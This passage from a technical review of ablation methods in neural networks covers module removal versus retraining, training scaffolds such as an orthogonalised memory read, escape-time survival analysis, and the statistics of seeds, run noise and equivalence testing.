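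Researchers compared removing a module with the retraining test, in which a new model is trained without the topic. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give the same loss. A model with 26 million weights, trained on children's stories, scored 0.61 on one topic after they removed that topic's module, and a model never trained on the topic scored 0.65. On general stories, the two models scored 0.94 and 0.96. Removal and retraining therefore gave similar results here, unlike in many ordinary models.

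A score of 0.61 doesn't mean that the module failed to contain the topic, because the model can learn much of what it needs from other stories. But the isolation is incomplete, since the shared part learned from 30% of the restricted batches. Roland and colleagues found similar agreement with retraining in models of up to 5 billion weights. When half of the data was unlabelled, removing modules suppressed the restricted topics better than filtering the training data did, probably because the modules absorbed some of the unlabelled text. These results show where a model stores an ability when its training is designed to separate abilities, but not where an ordinary model would store it.

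### When the receiving component gets unfamiliar input

The main objection to forward cuts is that the receiving component may fail because its input is unfamiliar, even if it never needed the information the connection carried. Li and Janson call this problem spoofing.

The objection that unfamiliar input caused the failure applies only to cuts that lower performance. Performance survived when Singh and colleagues cut layer 1 off from the output. Their cut into the queries is a useful comparison for the cuts into the values and keys, because it removed the same heads from the same network but left accuracy at 95.4%. Layer 2 therefore doesn't fail whenever part of its input is unusual, though the values and keys may still be more sensitive to unusual input than the queries.

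Cutting a connection can make a model fail because the part that receives the altered signal was not trained on it. Modular pretraining avoids much of this problem because the shared part often runs without each module during training. In an ordinary network, the experimenter can make the cut and then retrain only the receiving part. If performance recovers fully, the necessary information was still available, and the original failure was largely due to the receiving part's lack of training on the altered signal.

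In *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026) ran this control on a recurrent network, which updates a stored state at each step of a sequence. They added a module based on the cerebellum, a brain region involved in coordinating movement, that sends the recurrent network a correction at every step. A final layer, the readout, turns the stored state into an answer.

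The network learned two tasks with sequences of zeros and ones. In the matching task, it had to report whether the last digit matched the digit a set number of steps earlier. In the parity task, it had to report whether the number of ones in the most recent digits was odd or even. After training, the researchers set the module's correction to zero and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell by an average of 37 percentage points on matching and 45 on parity, which left parity accuracy close to chance.

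They then retrained only the readout with the correction still off. Accuracy on matching partly recovered at longer delays but stayed far below the intact network's, and accuracy on parity hardly recovered. Voce and colleagues report these more precise results in the appendix; in the main text, they write that accuracy did not recover. The experiments used three seeds.

A poorly matched readout therefore explains only a small part of the loss. But the researchers had also trained the recurrent weights with the correction present, and they did not retrain those weights after removing it. Without the correction, each step could produce an unusual state that disturbs the next. The experiment shows that the trained recurrent network relies on the correction, but not whether it needs the information in the correction or just can't operate properly without it.

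Recurrent networks can learn both tasks without the module. Voce and colleagues trained versions without it, enlarging the recurrent part to keep the total number of weights about the same. These reached a span of 31 digits on matching and 16.3 on parity, compared with 34.7 and 19 with the module. They took about twice as long to reach half of the best span. The module made learning faster and somewhat more successful, but a recurrent network needs it far less than the near-total failure on parity after the cut suggests.

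Retraining the recurrent weights after the cut would correct the remaining mismatch, but it would also let the network relearn the task in a different way, so a good score would not show that the necessary information had survived the cut. Retraining only the readout also allows some new learning. A useful control would train the same readout, for the same number of steps, on a recurrent network with random weights. If that readout improved as much as the one in the cut network, the recovery would not be evidence that anything from the original training had survived.

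## Testing whether a component was only a training scaffold

Identifying a training scaffold requires both removing the component and retraining without it. Aquino-Michaels did both for one step in a small network with a recurrent memory, and also studied why the step helped and how much of its apparent benefit depended on the training settings.

### The recall task and the orthogonalised read

In this task, the model reads 512 tokens that include key-value pairs. About 80% of the tokens are noise. When a key appears again, the model has to give the value that came with it. Accuracy is measured only on these answers, and a model that has learned nothing useful scores about 3%.

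The model is an mLSTM, a recurrent network that stores what it has read in a matrix of fixed size. This one has about 78,000 weights. Leaving out some scaling, the memory matrix M and the result of reading it with a query q are:

- M = Σ wᵤ kᵤvᵤᵀ
- read = qᵀM = Σ wᵤ (q · kᵤ) vᵤᵀ

Here kᵤ and vᵤ are the key and value vectors written at position u, and wᵤ is how strongly the model stored them. As in attention, values whose keys match the query contribute more to the result.

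Noise can dominate this mixture. Suppose the memory holds a noise pair with strength 10 and a useful pair with strength 1, and that the two keys are at right angles, as are the two values. If the query matches the noise key by 0.6 and the useful key by 0.8, the read contains 6 parts of the noise value and 0.8 parts of the useful one, even though the query matches the useful key better.

Orthogonalising the matrix sets all its strengths to 1, so the read contains 0.6 parts of the noise value and 0.8 parts of the useful one. It replaces M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths, with UVᵀ. *Faster SVD via Accelerated Newton-Schulz Iteration* (ICLR Blogposts) explains that if M has at least as many rows as columns, UVᵀ is the closest matrix to M whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

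The Newton–Schulz method approximates this by repeating a short calculation. Its simplest version scales the matrix down, then changes each strength s to 1.5s − 0.5s³ at each iteration. In the example, the ratio between the two strengths falls from 10 to 6.7 after one iteration, 3.1 after three and 1.5 after five.

The component under test is this *orthogonalised read*, with five iterations. Tambde reported in a June 2026 blog post that it greatly improves recall. It has no weights of its own and does not change the stored matrix, so an experimenter can switch it on or off in any model.

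### The four cells

Each run either stays near 3% or jumps to at least 90%, so Aquino-Michaels counted a run as solved when its accuracy reached 80%.

| | Orthogonalised read when the model runs | Plain read when the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the orthogonalised read | 9 of 16 runs solved | 7 of those 9 still solved |
| Trained with the plain read | 0 of 12 runs at chance rescued | 3 of 16 runs solved |

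With sequences twice as long, 10 of 16 runs solved the task with the orthogonalised read and 4 of 16 solved it without. Over both lengths, 19 of 32 runs solved it with the read and 7 of 32 without (p = 0.005).

Switching the component off in the models that had solved the task lowered their mean accuracy from 97% to 88%, and Aquino-Michaels gives the usual loss as 5 to 9 points. The models had therefore adapted to the component, but most could do the task without it. Assuming that none of the seven unsolved runs would have started working after the component was switched off, R is 2 runs, L is 4 and T is 6. The benefit left in the other weights is larger than the loss on removal, which fits a scaffold, although less clearly than in the invented example.

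Adding the component to the 12 failed models did nothing, so they needed more than a cleaner read from memory. To find out what was missing, Aquino-Michaels trained a linear decoder to recover each value from the memory, using the model's own stored key. In failed models, the decoder was right 52% of the time, compared with 5% when it used the wrong key. In solved models trained with the component, it was right 98% of the time. The failed models had stored much of the information but had not learned queries that could retrieve it. A separately trained decoder achieved the 52%, so the model might not reach it just by changing its queries.

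### Removing the component gradually

An abrupt switch gives the rest of the model no chance to adjust. Aquino-Michaels therefore also faded the component out during training, using

read = α × (orthogonalised read) + (1 − α) × (plain read)

with α falling from 1 to 0 over the last 30% of the 2,000 steps. These runs kept the learning rate constant. Of 16 runs, 12 finished with the plain read and an accuracy of at least 95.4%. Without the fade, 13 solved the task. The extra failure was a run that had only begun to learn the task when the fade was already under way.

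Reducing α only after the model succeeds avoids this problem. Once accuracy first reaches 80%, the program trains for another 200 steps and then reduces α to 0 over 500 steps. With this rule, 13 of 16 runs solved the task, and their mean accuracy with the plain read was 99.6%. The other three never reached 80% accuracy. On a harder version of the task, 7 of 8 runs succeeded, with a mean accuracy of 98.6%.

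The resulting networks are ordinary mLSTMs that need no extra computation, which is useful in practice. The 99.6% shows that training can turn a model with the component into a good one without it. It doesn't belong in the cell S(with, without), because the models kept learning during and after the fade. The abrupt switch, with its loss of 5 to 9 points, better measures how much the trained models relied on the component.

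Nine runs also trained for up to 900 steps past the planned 2,000 to complete the fade. The extra steps can't have inflated the number of solved runs, because the trigger had to occur within the original limit, but they probably improved accuracy.

### Testing explanations for the benefit

The orthogonalised read changes the size of the output, the balance of strengths and the gradients all at once. Aquino-Michaels trained other versions of the model to test these changes separately.

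| Version | Runs solved | Explanation under test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain read | 3 of 16 | – |
| Erases old content before each write | 2 of 16 | The memory needs to keep more directions in use |
| Frozen random keys | 3 of 16 | Training spoils the keys |
| Learning rate for queries and keys × 4 | 4 of 16 | Queries and keys learn too slowly |
| Rescaled memory, no iterations | 1 of 16 | The memory has the wrong overall size |
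| Orthogonalised forward pass, plain gradient | 0 of 8 | A better output is enough |
| Plain forward pass, orthogonalised gradient | 0 of 8 | A better gradient is enough |
| Exact least-squares read | 5 of 8 | The benefit is peculiar to Newton–Schulz |

The erasing version gives the clearest evidence that a richer memory isn't enough by itself. In the plain model, the memory soon uses only a few directions, with an effective number of about 2.6. Erasing old content raised this number to 9.9, higher than the 4.2 in the model with the orthogonalised read, but the task became no easier.

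Frozen random keys made no difference either, which counts against the idea that training damages the keys. The key matrices also looked much the same in runs that solved the task and runs that failed. With the higher learning rate, there was one extra success in 16, which gives little support to the idea that the queries and keys just needed larger updates.

The forward-only version uses the orthogonalised read to produce its output, but calculates gradients as if the read were plain. The backward-only version does the opposite. All 16 of these runs failed, compared with 7 of 16 for the full component, so neither half reproduces the benefit. But both versions train on a gradient that doesn't match the forward computation, which could harm training and hide a real benefit from either half.

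The least-squares read corrects for overlap between the stored keys by computing qᵀ(Σ kᵤkᵤᵀ + λI)⁻¹M, where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. It solved the task about as often as the orthogonalised read. This rules out explanations that depend on a quirk of the Newton–Schulz steps, and supports the idea that the model learns better when the read compensates for an unbalanced memory and the gradient passes through that correction.

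The amount of correction mattered too. One iteration solved 0 of 16 runs, three solved 6 and five solved 9.

Most of these tests can't rule out a small benefit. Two successes in 16 are compatible with a true success rate as high as 38%. The runs also stopped after 2,000 steps, so a version that would have succeeded at step 2,500 counts as a failure.

### A longer learning-rate schedule

In the original experiments, the learning rate fell to zero over 2,000 steps along a cosine curve. Aquino-Michaels repeated the runs with the plain read and stretched the curve to 4,000 steps. By step 2,000, 11 of 16 runs had solved the task, compared with 3 at the same step on the original schedule, and by step 4,000 the number had risen to 13.

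With the standard cosine formula, the learning rate at step 1,500 is 15% of its starting value on the short schedule and 69% on the long one. A run on the short schedule that had not started to improve by then had little chance of doing so.

A constant learning rate also helped. With it, 8 of 16 runs succeeded by step 2,000, and another 5 had already reached 57% to 70% accuracy. That is about as good as the orthogonalised read on the short schedule, which succeeded in 9 of 16 runs. Each step also takes about six times as long with the component. In the 12 minutes needed to train with the component for 2,000 steps, the plain model could train for 12,000 steps at a constant rate, and 14 of 16 runs succeeded.

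The component still helped when both versions used the long schedule. All 16 runs with it solved the task, half of them by about step 1,200, compared with step 1,600 for the plain read. The first comparison, 9 against 3, was therefore right about the direction of the effect. But most of the 13 runs that failed without the component needed only a better schedule or more time to learn the task.

### Escape times and censoring

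During training on this task, performance stays near chance for a long time and then rises suddenly, which Aquino-Michaels calls the escape. If a run is still on the plateau when training stops, its escape time is *censored*, meaning the experimenter knows only that it is longer than the run. Suppose five runs would escape at steps 800, 1,500, 1,900, 2,600 and 5,000. Stopping at 2,000 steps would give a success rate of 60% and stopping at 3,000 would give 80%, but neither result would show whether the remaining runs would ever escape.

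Survival analysis can handle runs that end without escaping (censored runs), just as it handles patients who are still alive at the end of a medical study. Its central quantity is the *hazard*, the chance that a run that has not yet escaped will escape in the next interval. Censored runs still count because each one provides many intervals in which no escape happened.

Aquino-Michaels estimated the hazard from 144 runs, using three constant learning rates, three levels of difficulty and eight seeds for each version. The orthogonalised read multiplied the hazard by 6.4, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 11.7. The estimate is based on 70 escapes.

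This is more informative than a success rate. In an invented example, the hazard is 1% per 100 steps with the plain read and 6.4% with the component.

| Steps | Solved, plain read | Solved, with the component | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 18.2% | 73.4% | 55.2 |
| 10,000 | 63.4% | 99.9% | 36.5 |
| 40,000 | 98.2% | 100.0% | 1.8 |

The component has the same effect in every row, yet a researcher would call it essential after training for 2,000 steps and dispensable after training for 40,000. Difficulty changes the gap in a similar way. The hazard on the hardest version of the recall task was only 0.14 times that on the easiest, so far fewer runs succeeded without the component within the limit. The multiplier showed no clear change with difficulty, but so few runs escaped that it could have differed threefold between levels.

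Comparing the orthogonalised read on the short schedule with the plain read at a constant rate gives a separate estimate of 1.5 (interval 0.6 to 4.3). This is consistent with the 6.4 because the plain model had the better schedule in this comparison.

Batch size, the number of examples in each training step, also affects escape. In the fitted model for the plain read, with learning rate η and batch size B:

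hazard ∝ η^3.04 × (η²/B)^−1.65

The second term represents gradient noise. Doubling the batch size about triples the hazard, while doubling the learning rate leaves it almost unchanged because the two terms nearly cancel. This explains a failed replication on Tambde's hardest task. With the original schedule but a batch size of 16, no run succeeded with either read. At the original batch size of 64, 5 of 8 runs succeeded with the component and 1 of 8 without it.

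In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) derived a law in the same two variables, which Aquino-Michaels cites as related. They studied grokking, in which a network begins to do well on new examples long after it has learned its training examples. In their linear networks, the logarithm of the escape time grows with B/η, so a larger batch lengthens the wait, whereas on the recall task it shortens it. Noise seems to help their networks escape a trap but to hinder learning on the recall task, so an experimenter can't use either result to predict which way batch size will matter on a new task.

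Escape times can also vary widely. In *Feature Lottery?* (2026), another study of grokking, the average escape time rose from 8,900 steps with a weight decay of 1.0 to 147,167 with a weight decay of 0.1. With no weight decay, none of three runs escaped within 50,000 steps, but the runs with a weight decay of 0.1 would probably have looked like failures at 50,000 steps too. A claim that weight decay is necessary would require training the runs without it for much longer.

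### Fading and switching in other models

Gradual removal can change which of the four patterns a component shows. In *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to recall key–value pairs. They added a learned bias to each attention score, and this bias depended on the distance between the two positions. They multiplied the bias by a gate between 0 and 1, so a gate of 0 removes it.

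| Treatment of the bias in training | Accuracy with the bias off |
|---|---|
| Model learns the gate freely | 9.5% |
| Off throughout | 9.1% |
| Gate at 0.5 for 600 steps, faded over 450, then off | 73.4% |
| Gate at 0.5, switched off at step 1,050 | 29.3% |
| Gate at 0.5, switched off at step 600 | 9.7% |
| Free gate, then 2,550 extra steps with the bias off | 17.8% |

With a free gate and the bias on, accuracy was 77.2%. The first two rows therefore look like those of a carrier, with R at 67.7 points and L at only 0.4. But the same architecture could do the task without the bias after the bias was gradually faded out. So a component that carries the behaviour after one kind of training may be removable after another.

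The abrupt switch at step 1,050 is a good control because it allows the same 2,550 steps without the bias as the fade does, so extra training alone can't explain the result. A fade in only two steps reached 21.2%, while three smoother curves reached about 75%.

Yang and colleagues also found that the attention heads that do the recall became important only after the bias had gone. They saved the model every 300 steps, so the timing is rough, but it suggests that the fade left the model able to finish learning by itself. Runs with the bias off throughout lasted only 3,600 steps, so late escapes remain possible here as well.

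On another task, linear regression from examples in the input, the model learned almost as well with the bias off throughout training, with a loss of 0.0722 compared with 0.0656 for a free gate with the bias on. Switching off the bias in the free-gate model raised its loss to 0.1296, so that model had learned to depend on the bias. Fading the bias out avoided this dependence and gave a final loss of 0.0646.

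An abrupt switch doesn't always fail. In *Scaffold Then Internalize*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures. Early in training, they replaced the keys and values in one attention layer with ones that a separate, pretrained network computed from the clean picture. The model has no clean picture to use when it generates a new one, so this component has to be removed. They measured quality by FID, which compares generated pictures with real ones; lower is better. After 100,000 steps, ordinary training gave an FID of 39.4, and training with the component followed by an abrupt switch gave 22.45.

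Adding a loss that trained the model's own keys and values to match the supplied ones improved this to 14.51. With that loss, switching gradually brought no further gain. Perhaps a component can be removed abruptly once the model has learned to produce a similar signal itself, something the recall transformer would have had to learn more slowly during the fade. This is a guess, because the two studies differ in almost everything else.

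Fu and colleagues also supplied knowledge that the pretrained network had gained from other images. Their comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from this knowledge and how much from a stable signal in that layer. Supplying keys and values from an untrained network would help separate the two.

Two studies of language models removed standard parts after training. In one, *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) compared three models, each trained for 16,000 steps. One kept its positional embeddings, which encode each token's position for attention, one never had them, and one had them removed after 14,000 steps. The third model matched the loss of the model that kept them and ended with lower perplexity than the model that never had them.

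Gelberg and colleagues also offer a reason why positional embeddings help early in training. At the start, all token vectors are nearly alike, so a model without the embeddings attends almost equally to every earlier token. They proved that the gradients that would teach it to attend by position are then small. The last 2,000 steps let the model adapt, so the experiment, like the gradual fade in the recurrent memory, shows that training can remove the dependence on the embeddings, but not that the model had none.

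In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the normalisation layers from GPT-2 models by replacing each layer's varying scale factor with a constant. Removing all the layers at once damaged the models beyond repair, but it worked to remove them one at a time with some fine-tuning after each. The largest model, with 1.5 billion weights, had a loss of 2.505, compared with 2.480 for a control that kept its normalisation and had the same amount of fine-tuning.

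Longer fine-tuning did not close this gap, so the layers still seem slightly useful in the finished model. The average can also hide rare failures. On a second collection of text, the same model's mean loss was 130.2, against 2.44 for the original, although the medians were 1.09 and 1.01. A tiny number of texts caused nearly all of the difference in means. Baroni and colleagues did not train the models without normalisation from the start, so their experiment tests only whether the layers are needed once training is finished.

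### Extra cells in a spiking network

In Keskin's simulation, 80% of the networks trained with extra cells could lose them without harm, but 15 of the 50 networks that never had them failed to learn. In the failed networks that Keskin tracked during training, accuracy stayed at chance for all 50 passes through the data. Keskin takes this as evidence that the cells do more than speed up learning, since a network that was merely learning slowly should show some improvement.

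The recurrent-memory study weakens that argument. Its runs also stayed near chance before improving, and many that looked like failures succeeded on a longer schedule. Keskin's learning rate also followed a cosine curve that ended with the last pass. Training the failed networks on a longer schedule would show whether they were unable to learn or only needed more time.

The failure rate without the cells is also uncertain. A repeat of the first 25 seeds produced only 2 failures. If those seeds gave the same result in the main experiment, as Keskin implies, the other 25 must have produced 13 of the 15 failures. A split that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in 500, so something besides the seed may have differed between the two halves.

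None of 13 new networks failed when trained without the cells from the start. When Keskin removed the cells partway through training, 2 of 13 networks failed after losing them at 5 passes, 1 of 12 at 10 passes and 1 of 12 at 25. These numbers are too small to establish a critical period.

Keskin notes that an important control is missing. Ordinary connections along the cells' direct route from input to output might have helped just as much. Without that comparison, the route alone could be the scaffold, regardless of the cells' special properties.

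### Written hints for agents

The skill bank in *PATS* is a set of written hints that changes as the agent improves. The program adds advice when the agent rarely succeeds and removes redundant advice once the agent succeeds reliably. Freezing the bank after 50 of the 150 training steps halved its 7-point benefit on household tasks, and agents tested without the hints succeeded 77.1% of the time.

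The last figure suggests that updating the hints helps, but the evidence is weak. The figure is an average of three runs, and its standard deviation of 4.8 points is larger than the 3.6-point difference from the full method. Even the agents without the bank had some exposure to hints, because all three versions started from a model that had already practised reading and using them. A version without that practice would test the whole contribution of the hints.

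The same paper includes results for SkillRL, an earlier method that normally keeps its hints when the agent is in use. These results show how much the pattern can depend on the method and the model.

| Method and model size | Tested with hints | Tested without hints | Trained and tested without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATS, 1.5 billion weights | 79.1% | 80.7% | 73.6% |
| SkillRL, 1.5 billion | 71.9% | 47.4% | 67.9% |
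| SkillRL, 7 billion | 91.4% | 84.8% | 71.7% |

For the smaller SkillRL model, L is about −20 points, so when tested without hints, it did much worse after training with hints than after plain reinforcement learning. For the larger model, L is about +13 points, and the hints were mostly a scaffold. The SkillRL comparison is less controlled because its plain baseline did not have the same preparation before reinforcement learning.

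### The opposite use of "scaffold"

All the studies above use "scaffold" in the builders' sense, for a support that is taken down when the building can stand without it. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, instead use the word for features that stay and that the finished model relies on.

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on checkpoints of two language models and followed individual features through training. In the smaller model, with 160 million weights, 51 features persisted through most of the checkpoints, and 37 of them were already present after the first 1% of training. They call these features the "carrier scaffold". Removing all 51 from the finished model raised its loss by 0.90. Removing 49 similarly broad features that had not persisted raised it by 0.57, and removing 52 narrow features lowered it by only 0.01.

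In the smaller model, the persistent features were clearly more important than narrow ones. It is less certain that they were more important than broad features that did not persist, because the intervals overlap, but this gap was clearer in a model with 410 million weights, at 0.52 against 0.14. Stecher and colleagues did not train a model while suppressing the persistent features, so their results don't show whether the model's abilities could have formed without them.

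## Judging whether a difference between training runs is real

Two runs of the same training program can end with different scores when only the seed has changed. A retraining ablation compares runs with and without a component, so some or all of the difference between them may come from the seed. With one run of each version, you can't tell how much.

*Phantom Gains* (2026) trained a model on its own majority-vote answers with three seeds and tested each run on the same 175 problems. With the first seed, the model learned to solve 20 problems and lost the ability to solve 11. With the second it gained 19 and lost 29, and with the third it gained 18 and lost 24. Someone who ran only the first seed would have reported an improvement, although the other two seeds produced net losses.

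Scores can also fall into separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition with different seeds formed a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster when tested on longer problems. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) followed ten seeds at each of five sizes of the Pythia language model. It linked the sudden, random appearance of abilities to when a model learns the attention patterns a task needs. If each version is trained only once, the comparison could therefore be between a lucky run and an unlucky one.

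### Why more prompts can't replace more seeds

If each run has its own test set, the average score over n runs has a variance of

(σ² + v) / n

Here σ² is the variance between training runs, and v is the variance from the choice of test items. Adding test items reduces v but not σ².

Suppose that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that the model answers about 80% of questions correctly. With one run and 1,000 questions, the total standard deviation is 2.4 points. Using 100,000 questions lowers it only to 2.0, while four runs with 1,000 questions each lower it to 1.2.

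In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, Knopov and Shvai (2026) simulated 95% intervals calculated from the test items alone. When seeds mattered most, these intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time. Adding runs didn't help, because the calculation still treated the trained models as fixed.

Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reducing each run to one number before calculating any interval, and using at least 10 seeds.

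Prompts are still the right unit of analysis for a claim about one finished model. For example, *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares removing a direction with removing random directions from the same model, but to test a convolution layer it compares 8 independently trained models that have the layer with 4 that don't.

### Seeds, repeated runs and repeated evaluations

Two runs with the same seed can also differ. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and training can amplify the tiny rounding differences that result. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found that this variation can matter as much as changing all the starting weights. The size of this *run noise* depends on the hardware and software. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), Reveron-Fonseca repeated six small training runs on a laptop processor and got exactly the same weights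 every time.

An experimenter can separate run noise from variation between seeds by repeating one seed many times and comparing the spread of results with the spread across different seeds. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) used 50 runs of each kind. Estimating noise without repeated runs is risky. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) first estimated the noise as 0.0102 from the spread of the effects under study, but repeated runs gave 0.0036.

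Giving both arms the same starting weights and data order keeps the comparison fair, but may not make it more precise. If scores have variance τ² in each arm, and ρ is the correlation between runs that share a seed, the variance of the difference within a pair is

2τ²(1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.5 halves the variance, and a correlation of 0 leaves it unchanged. The correlation may be low because training is sensitive to small changes. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) used separate seeds for the starting weights, the data order and the random changes to training images. In full-length training, varying any one seed produced as much variation as varying all three. Removing a component while keeping the seed could likewise change the result as much as a new seed would.

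Scoring also adds noise when a model samples its outputs. Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 agents with a recurrent memory to find an object in a small grid, and counted the task as learned when two consecutive checks passed a threshold. Replaying the same saved checkpoints with new random choices changed this result for 8 of the 30 agents. Detecting a 10-point difference between these agents and ones without memory would take 93 seeds using the yes-or-no result, but 11 using the final success rate.

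Counting successful runs was still reasonable on the recall task in the previous section, because few runs ended near the threshold and noise could hardly change the count. If many scores lie close to the threshold, the scores themselves are a better measure.

Re-running failed attempts without the change being tested can show how much of an apparent improvement is noise. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested a small network that takes over a simulated robot arm when it stalls. On one task, 63.5% of failed attempts succeeded when re-run with the corrector, but 43.2% succeeded when re-run without it. The robot's ordinary success rate also varied by 14.5 points over eleven rounds of testing with identical code, more than chance would explain. Researchers should therefore test both conditions in the same round.

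### Two calculations with eight runs

Suppose a behaviour forms in 6 of 8 runs with a component and in 2 of 8 without it. Fisher's exact test measures how often so uneven a split would arise if the component made no difference. There are 12,870 ways to choose which 8 of the 16 runs succeed. In 849 of them, at least six successes fall in the first arm, and in another 849 they fall in the second. The two-sided p-value is

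(849 + 849) / 12,870 ≈ 0.13

At this sample size, a gap between 75% and 25% isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level. One more success with the component, or one fewer without it, would have given p = 0.04. Even if the true rates were 75% and 25%, an experiment this small would reach significance only about 40% of the time. With 16 runs per arm, the same rates (12 successes against 4) would give p ≈ 0.012.

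The recall task's main comparison, 9 of 16 against 3 of 16, gives p ≈ 0.07 by the same test.

Now suppose none of 8 runs succeeds without the component. If the true success rate is p, the chance of eight failures is (1 − p)⁸. This equals 0.05 when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

The data are compatible, at one-sided 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 31%. It would take 59 failures in a row to bring that limit below 5%. The limit applies only to the training length and schedule used.

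If the behaviour forms in 6 of 8 runs with the component and 0 of 8 without it, then p ≈ 0.007. This strongly suggests that the component makes the behaviour more likely to form, but a handful of failed runs rarely justifies the much stronger claim that the behaviour cannot form without it.

### An audit of two apparent effects

In *Where Cognition Lives*, Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026) re-examined two of their own findings. Their models are small transformers with a recurrent module that can run for up to 24 steps before the model answers. Adding another module to control this computation seemed to lower accuracy by 0.055 (p = 0.011).

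The researchers then trained new models with and without the control module, following a plan they had fixed in advance. This time the effect was −0.011, with an interval from −0.068 to +0.045. The interval contains both zero and the original −0.055, so the replication neither confirmed nor refuted the effect.

They put run noise at about 0.04 to 0.05, nearly as large as the original effect. Sharing a seed between the arms doesn't cancel this noise, because each run has its own. They therefore now require at least two independent runs for each combination of seed and model version for any effect below about 0.05.

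For example, suppose the run noise is 0.045 and there are six seeds, ignoring other variation. With one run per cell, the average difference has a standard error of 0.026, so only estimates beyond about 0.05 would be significant. A true effect of 0.02 could reach significance only if noise exaggerated it. Two runs per cell lower the standard error to 0.018. Twelve seeds with one run each would be at least as precise for the same number of runs, but only repeats of the same seed can measure run noise separately.

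More runs would not have corrected the other error. When the recurrent module controlled when it stopped, the model scored 0.921 on a measure of accuracy that gives some problems more weight. When a separate program fixed the number of steps in advance, the best score was 0.698. The gap of 0.223 seemed to show that letting the model monitor its own progress helped.

The two arms produced their answers differently. If xₙ is the module's state after step n, and pₙ is the weight it gives to stopping there, the outputs were:

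- self-chosen stopping: Σ pₙxₙ, a weighted mixture of all the states;
- fixed number of steps: x_k, the single state after the last step k.

The final layer, which turns this output into an answer, had trained only on mixtures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the states after each of three steps are 0, 4 and 10, and the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The mixture is 6.2. The average stopping point is 2.3 steps, which rounds to 2, so the fixed arm outputs the second state, 4. The final layer may turn that 4 into a wrong answer, even though both arms did the same computation.

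Arrabal-Campos and colleagues checked this by applying both readouts to the same recorded states. Self-chosen stopping beat a uniform number of steps by 0.430. The readout accounted for 0.383 of this gap, the number of steps chosen for each problem accounted for 0.047, and other differences in how the model ran accounted for none.

They then used mixtures in both arms and gave each problem the stopping weights of a different problem. This kept the average number of steps the same but changed the number for a typical problem by 1.44. The score fell by 0.0011, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0019, so matching the amount of computation to the problem barely improved the score. The 0.223 had seemed to measure this same effect, but it came from a different comparison.

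All twelve trained models had the same mismatch, so adding seeds would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number. An ablation has this problem whenever removing a component also changes how the model's state is converted into a score, for example through a different output layer or a different rule for choosing the checkpoint. Where possible, the experimenter should save the states and score them both ways.

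### What makes a null result informative

If an ablation shows no significant difference, the component may do nothing, or the test may be unable to detect its effect. A *positive control* checks for the second possibility by including an effect the test should detect.

In a companion paper, *Can a Dynamic Internal Field Govern a Transformer's Cognition?* (2026), the same researchers tested whether a model's earlier states help predict if its answer will be right, beyond what the last state already shows. They measured this by AUC, the chance that the predictor ranks a right answer above a wrong one. They first planted artificial signals in the data and found that an early version of the predictor was overfitting, which lowered its AUC by about 0.018 and could have hidden a real effect. The corrected version's AUC rose by 0.026 with a planted signal and fell by 0.001 without one. On the real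 data, the gain was 0.0007 (interval −0.0065 to +0.0079), well below the threshold of 0.03 they had set beforehand.

Positive controls also work when ablating parts of a finished model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ablated directions chosen because they should affect the prediction of a particular word. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 79% of them in layer 4 and all in layer 8, so a negative result is weaker evidence in layer 4 than in layer 8. The control's effect should also be about as small as the effects that matter. In the running example, removing all of layer 2 would show only that the test can detect complete failure.

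The experimenter also has to decide beforehand how small a difference would be unimportant. If that margin is δ, an *equivalence test* succeeds when the whole 90% interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ. The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each end. For an 80% chance of success when the two versions are truly equal, each needs about

n ≥ 2s²(1.645 + 1.282)² / δ²

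runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs. Halving the margin therefore requires about four times as many.

Knopov and Shvai applied this to an earlier comparison of two training methods, with two runs of each and a margin of 0.01. The methods differed by only 0.0056, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043. With s at 0.0080, the formula gives 11 runs per method, and a correction for small samples raises this to 12. With two runs, the chance of establishing equivalence was about 3% even if the methods were identical. Because s was estimated from only four runs, the required number could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to several hundred. Knopov and Shvai recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method and at least five in the final test.

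A margin calculated from the results can't replace one fixed in advance, because some margin will always be wide enough to fit them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats margins calculated this way only as limits on how large an effect could be.

Sheng and colleagues set an equivalence margin of 5 percentage points before their main tests. Their comparisons show why an equivalence result doesn't mean "no effect". Most of the 90% intervals below were converted from the published 95% intervals.

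| Change to the robot corrector | Effect on success (points) | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on all 175 example rescues instead of a selected 87 | −1.0 | −3.1 to +1.1 | Equivalent within 5 points |
| Use a timer instead of a stall detector | −2.2 | −4.3 to −0.1 | No more than a few points, but probably not zero |
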